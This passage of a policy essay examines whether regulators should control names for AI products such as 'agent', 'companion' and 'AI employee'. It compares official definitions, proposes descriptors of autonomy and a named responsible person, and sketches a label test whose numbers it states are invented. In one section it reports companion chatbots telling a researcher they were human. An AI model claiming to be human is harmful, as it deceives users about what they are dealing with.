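A regulator looking for an official definition of "agent" would find several. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published one in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, used another in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). AI companies have their own, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The last two columns of the table below apply each definition to a simple example.

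| Source of the definition | What makes a system an agent | A chatbot that only answers | A robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | It senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals | Unclear | Yes |
| NIST | A generative AI model has tools and can choose between actions | No | No |
| Bent | It meets the three requirements above | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | It independently accomplishes tasks for the user | Unclear | Yes |
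| Anthropic | A language model directs its own work and its use of tools | No | No |

None of these definitions is wrong for its purpose. NIST wanted advice on security, so its definition covers systems that an attacker could hijack to cause lasting changes elsewhere. NIST describes its wider programme on agents as covering industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity, none of which is a label for consumers.

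The international standard is meant for non-specialists as well as experts, but some of its terms would confuse shoppers. It defines a system as "autonomous" only if the system can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. By that definition, a program that books flights without supervision isn't autonomous if it only books flights. Most readers would therefore misunderstand an advertisement that used the word correctly.

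The general AI terms in ISO/IEC's standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* do not include "assistant" or "companion". A 2025 draft amendment, due for publication in March 2027, adds "large language model" and "prompt" but still omits the other two.

The more basic problem is that these standards help experts classify systems consistently, while a consumer label has to help buyers draw the right conclusions. Buyers can still misunderstand a product even when an expert has applied the definition perfectly. Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary users understand "agent" better after reading any of the definitions.

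### A plain descriptor

A company could keep its chosen name and print a standard line beside it. The best raw material comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its 2026 working paper on agents, which PPC Land summarizes, describes four levels of autonomy in taking action. They translate easily into plain language:

| Who controls the action | Possible descriptor |
|---|---|
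| The system recommends, and a person decides whether to act | "Gives advice only" |
| The system acts if a person approves | "Asks before it acts" |
| The system acts unless a person stops it | "Acts unless you stop it" |
| The system acts without human involvement | "Acts without asking" |

The descriptors are illustrative, and the OECD did not propose them as consumer labels. But its staff argue in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* that classifying systems by autonomy and other features could help governments regulate them.

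Users seem to need this information. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people were mistaken about when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they were unsure how far it would go.

A descriptor has to give users new information, unlike the banner Ibrahim and colleagues tested, "This chatbot is AI, not human". Many buyers would learn something from "Acts unless you stop it", but they might not behave differently.

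The rule is also open to abuse. If an agent completes a payment within a second, "unless you stop it" is technically true but useless, so the rule would need a minimum time to object. Many products also let users change how often the software asks for approval, so the line would have to appear on the screen and change with the setting.

The four levels describe actions, and a companion may take none, so its descriptor would have to cover other facts, such as whether it remembers conversations and whether its maker earns more when people chat longer. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has urged AI providers to make clear the limits of their chatbots' financial advice.

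### Duties that depend on behaviour

Some problems have little to do with a product's name. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that one character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, replied "I am quite human, I assure you". Users may take such answers as part of the fiction, but if the answers mislead someone, renaming the app an "assistant" wouldn't help.

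*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, proposes that the EU classify AI services as high-risk if they have a significant potential to form relationships with users. That would bring stricter safety and transparency duties. The paper also argues that a single notice at the start may not be enough when the business depends on long and intimate conversations. The proposed classification could cover a general-purpose chatbot sold as an assistant if it had the same potential to form relationships.

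The EU is considering rules on manipulative and addictive design. In a consultation that closed in October 2025, consumer organizations called for tighter rules and platforms such as TikTok disagreed, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. The dispute was about digital products in general, so it gives little idea of what AI companies would accept on naming.

Regulators can test behaviour by posing as users, as Phillips did, but they can't read millions of private conversations. In the United States, federal and state regulators may also conflict. The FTC has warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The warning, part of a proposed policy statement, would make little sense if applied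 to a company that stops its chatbot from claiming to be human, because the altered answer is true. A company that suppresses its chatbot's opinions to comply with New York's rules for minors might have more reason to worry about the FTC.

Behavioural duties also take effect too late to shape what users expect when they buy a product. Such duties can stop a chatbot from claiming to love its user, but that user may already have paid for a year in advance, expecting what the word "companion" suggested.

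### Objections to regulating words

A reserved label such as "companion" would be accurate for some uses of a general-purpose chatbot and misleading for others. Descriptions of when the system needs approval to act and what it remembers would work better, because they stay true whatever the conversation is about.

Words also change faster than statutes. Bent traces "agent" in AI research to a paper from 1973. By 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that it might become "a noise term". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) found that descriptions of agents differed starkly and that those of products were often ambiguous. Most implied that the system takes at least one step without the user's input, which is a very low bar. Some researchers prefer a loose definition, and Bent acknowledges their worry that a strict one would exclude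 promising work. That worry is a weaker argument for loose terms in advertising, because a company can call a research project whatever it likes until it sells it.

The U.S. Constitution protects commercial speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, the government may ban misleading advertising, but to restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, it has to show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. A ban on "companion" would be hard to defend under this test because many users do feel that they have company, and no published experiment has isolated the word's effect.

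In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the US Supreme Court let Texas forbid optometrists to practise under trade names, partly because a practice could replace its staff and keep the name. A company can similarly replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the chatbot's name. But the Texas ban covered trade names, which mean nothing until the public learns what they stand for, while "companion" is an ordinary English word that people already understand.

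Factual disclosures are easier to defend. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can generally require advertisers to add factual, uncontroversial information if this helps prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. A disclosure such as "asks before it acts" should qualify, but "has no feelings" might not, because some philosophers would dispute it.

American regulators have political reasons for caution too. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) likens the FTC's AI policy to its 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post mocked the FTC as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

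### Is a humbler name safer?

Banning impressive words would help only if their replacements did less harm, which is doubtful. Trust was higher after people watched Chen and colleagues' film presenting AI as a tool, and the "toddler" travel bot appealed to people once they had tried it.

Neither result shows that modest names are dangerous. But if a regulator bans "AI analyst" and companies switch to "analysis tool", the regulator can't assume that people will check the output more carefully, so the new name needs testing as much as the old one.

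### A responsible person instead of a forbidden word

Banning sellers from calling an AI system an "employee" would probably achieve little at work, because consumer law governs what sellers say, not how employers present the system to staff. A company could buy an "invoice tool", give it a human name and introduce it as a member of the accounts team. Wiles and colleagues found a drop in error detection only among managers whose firms already listed AI on their organizational charts, which suggests that the employer's own practice matters more than the seller's wording.

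An alternative is to let companies use any label but require a named person to answer for each system. Existing law only partly does this. In November 2026 New Zealand's Commerce Commission reminded businesses that they are liable for what their AI tells customers, even if they bought the tool from someone else. "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," its deputy chair said, as quoted in News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). Customers therefore know whom to sue, but this liability doesn't establish who within the business should have caught the mistake.

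Wiles and colleagues recommend naming such a person. The rule would be a formality unless that person had the authority to pause the system, access to its records and enough time to check its work. Suppose a company names one manager for 40 agents, each producing 50 documents a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking everything would take about 67 hours a day. A manager who did nothing else for seven hours a day could check 210 of the 2,000 documents, or about 10%, and would take the blame for errors they had no realistic way to prevent.

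The rule would therefore have to limit how much one person can be responsible for, or specify which outputs always need a check, such as payments above a certain amount. An employer could set the rule itself, or a regulator could require a register of the systems used for high-risk work and the people responsible for them. The obvious way to evade the rule is to give the responsibility to a junior employee who can't refuse it.

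Researchers could easily test the idea by adding one sentence to the story about ALEX-3, telling managers that they are personally accountable for its drafts. If managers at firms that list AI on the organizational chart then caught as many errors as those who reviewed a tool's drafts, there would be little reason to forbid calling AI an "employee".

### A label test

For products whose mistakes can cause serious harm, a regulator could require evidence of how the name affects users' expectations. No regulator appears to do this yet. All numbers in the design below are invented.

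A company wants to sell invoice-checking software as an "AI employee". An independent laboratory recruits 800 people who handle invoices professionally and randomly assigns them to two equal groups. Both groups read the same facts about the product and see the same recorded output. One group reads that an "AI employee" produced the output, and the other reads that "invoice software" did.

All participants then answer a few factual questions about the product, such as whether it can pay an invoice without approval. They also review 40 of the product's decisions, including 10 in which the regulator has planted errors, because people can answer the questions correctly and still overestimate the product. The drivers who learned about "AutonoDrive" knew that they had to watch the road but still expected too much of the system.

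| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Questions about the product | At least 85% of the "AI employee" group answer each one correctly |
| Planted errors caught | At most 5 percentage points lower than in the "invoice software" group |
| Correct decisions wrongly rejected | At most 5 percentage points higher than in the "invoice software" group |

The third measure stops a name from passing merely because it makes people reject everything.

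The company has to show that the harm is small, which is stricter than failing to find any. If the share of errors caught varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 400 give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 points either way. The label passes only if the whole interval stays below a 5-point drop:

| Measured drop in errors caught | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
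| 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 | Pass |
| 3 points | −0.5 to 6.5 | Not proven, so the company needs a larger test |
| 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 | Fail |

A rule that required only "no significant difference" would reward small, poor studies. A study with 50 people in each group would miss a real 7-point drop caused by a label about 71% of the time. Under the stricter rule, a label with no effect has about an 80% chance of passing the test on errors if the study has 400 people per group, so honest companies have a reason to run a large study.

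Companies could still repeat the test until they passed by chance. A label that causes a drop of exactly 5 points has a 2.5% chance of passing on any single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The laboratory should therefore register every test in advance and publish all the results.

The choice of participants also matters. "AI employee" might have passed a test on managers in general, despite the drop that Wiles and colleagues found among the 23% whose firms listed AI on the organizational chart. The laboratory would need to recruit 400 managers per group directly from such firms, because a random sample would need about 1,740 per group to include that many. It should also repeat the test after a month of use to see whether the effect fades or grows.

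A new test would make sense after any update that changes the right answer to one of the questions, such as one that lets the software pay invoices by itself. A new model wouldn't always require one.

The method suits assistants and agents better than companions. Researchers can test whether a companion's users know who can read their conversations, and whether they follow a deliberately bad recommendation. But there is no correct amount of affection to feel for a chatbot, so a regulator could set pass marks for what users believe about how a companion works, and not for how close they feel to it.
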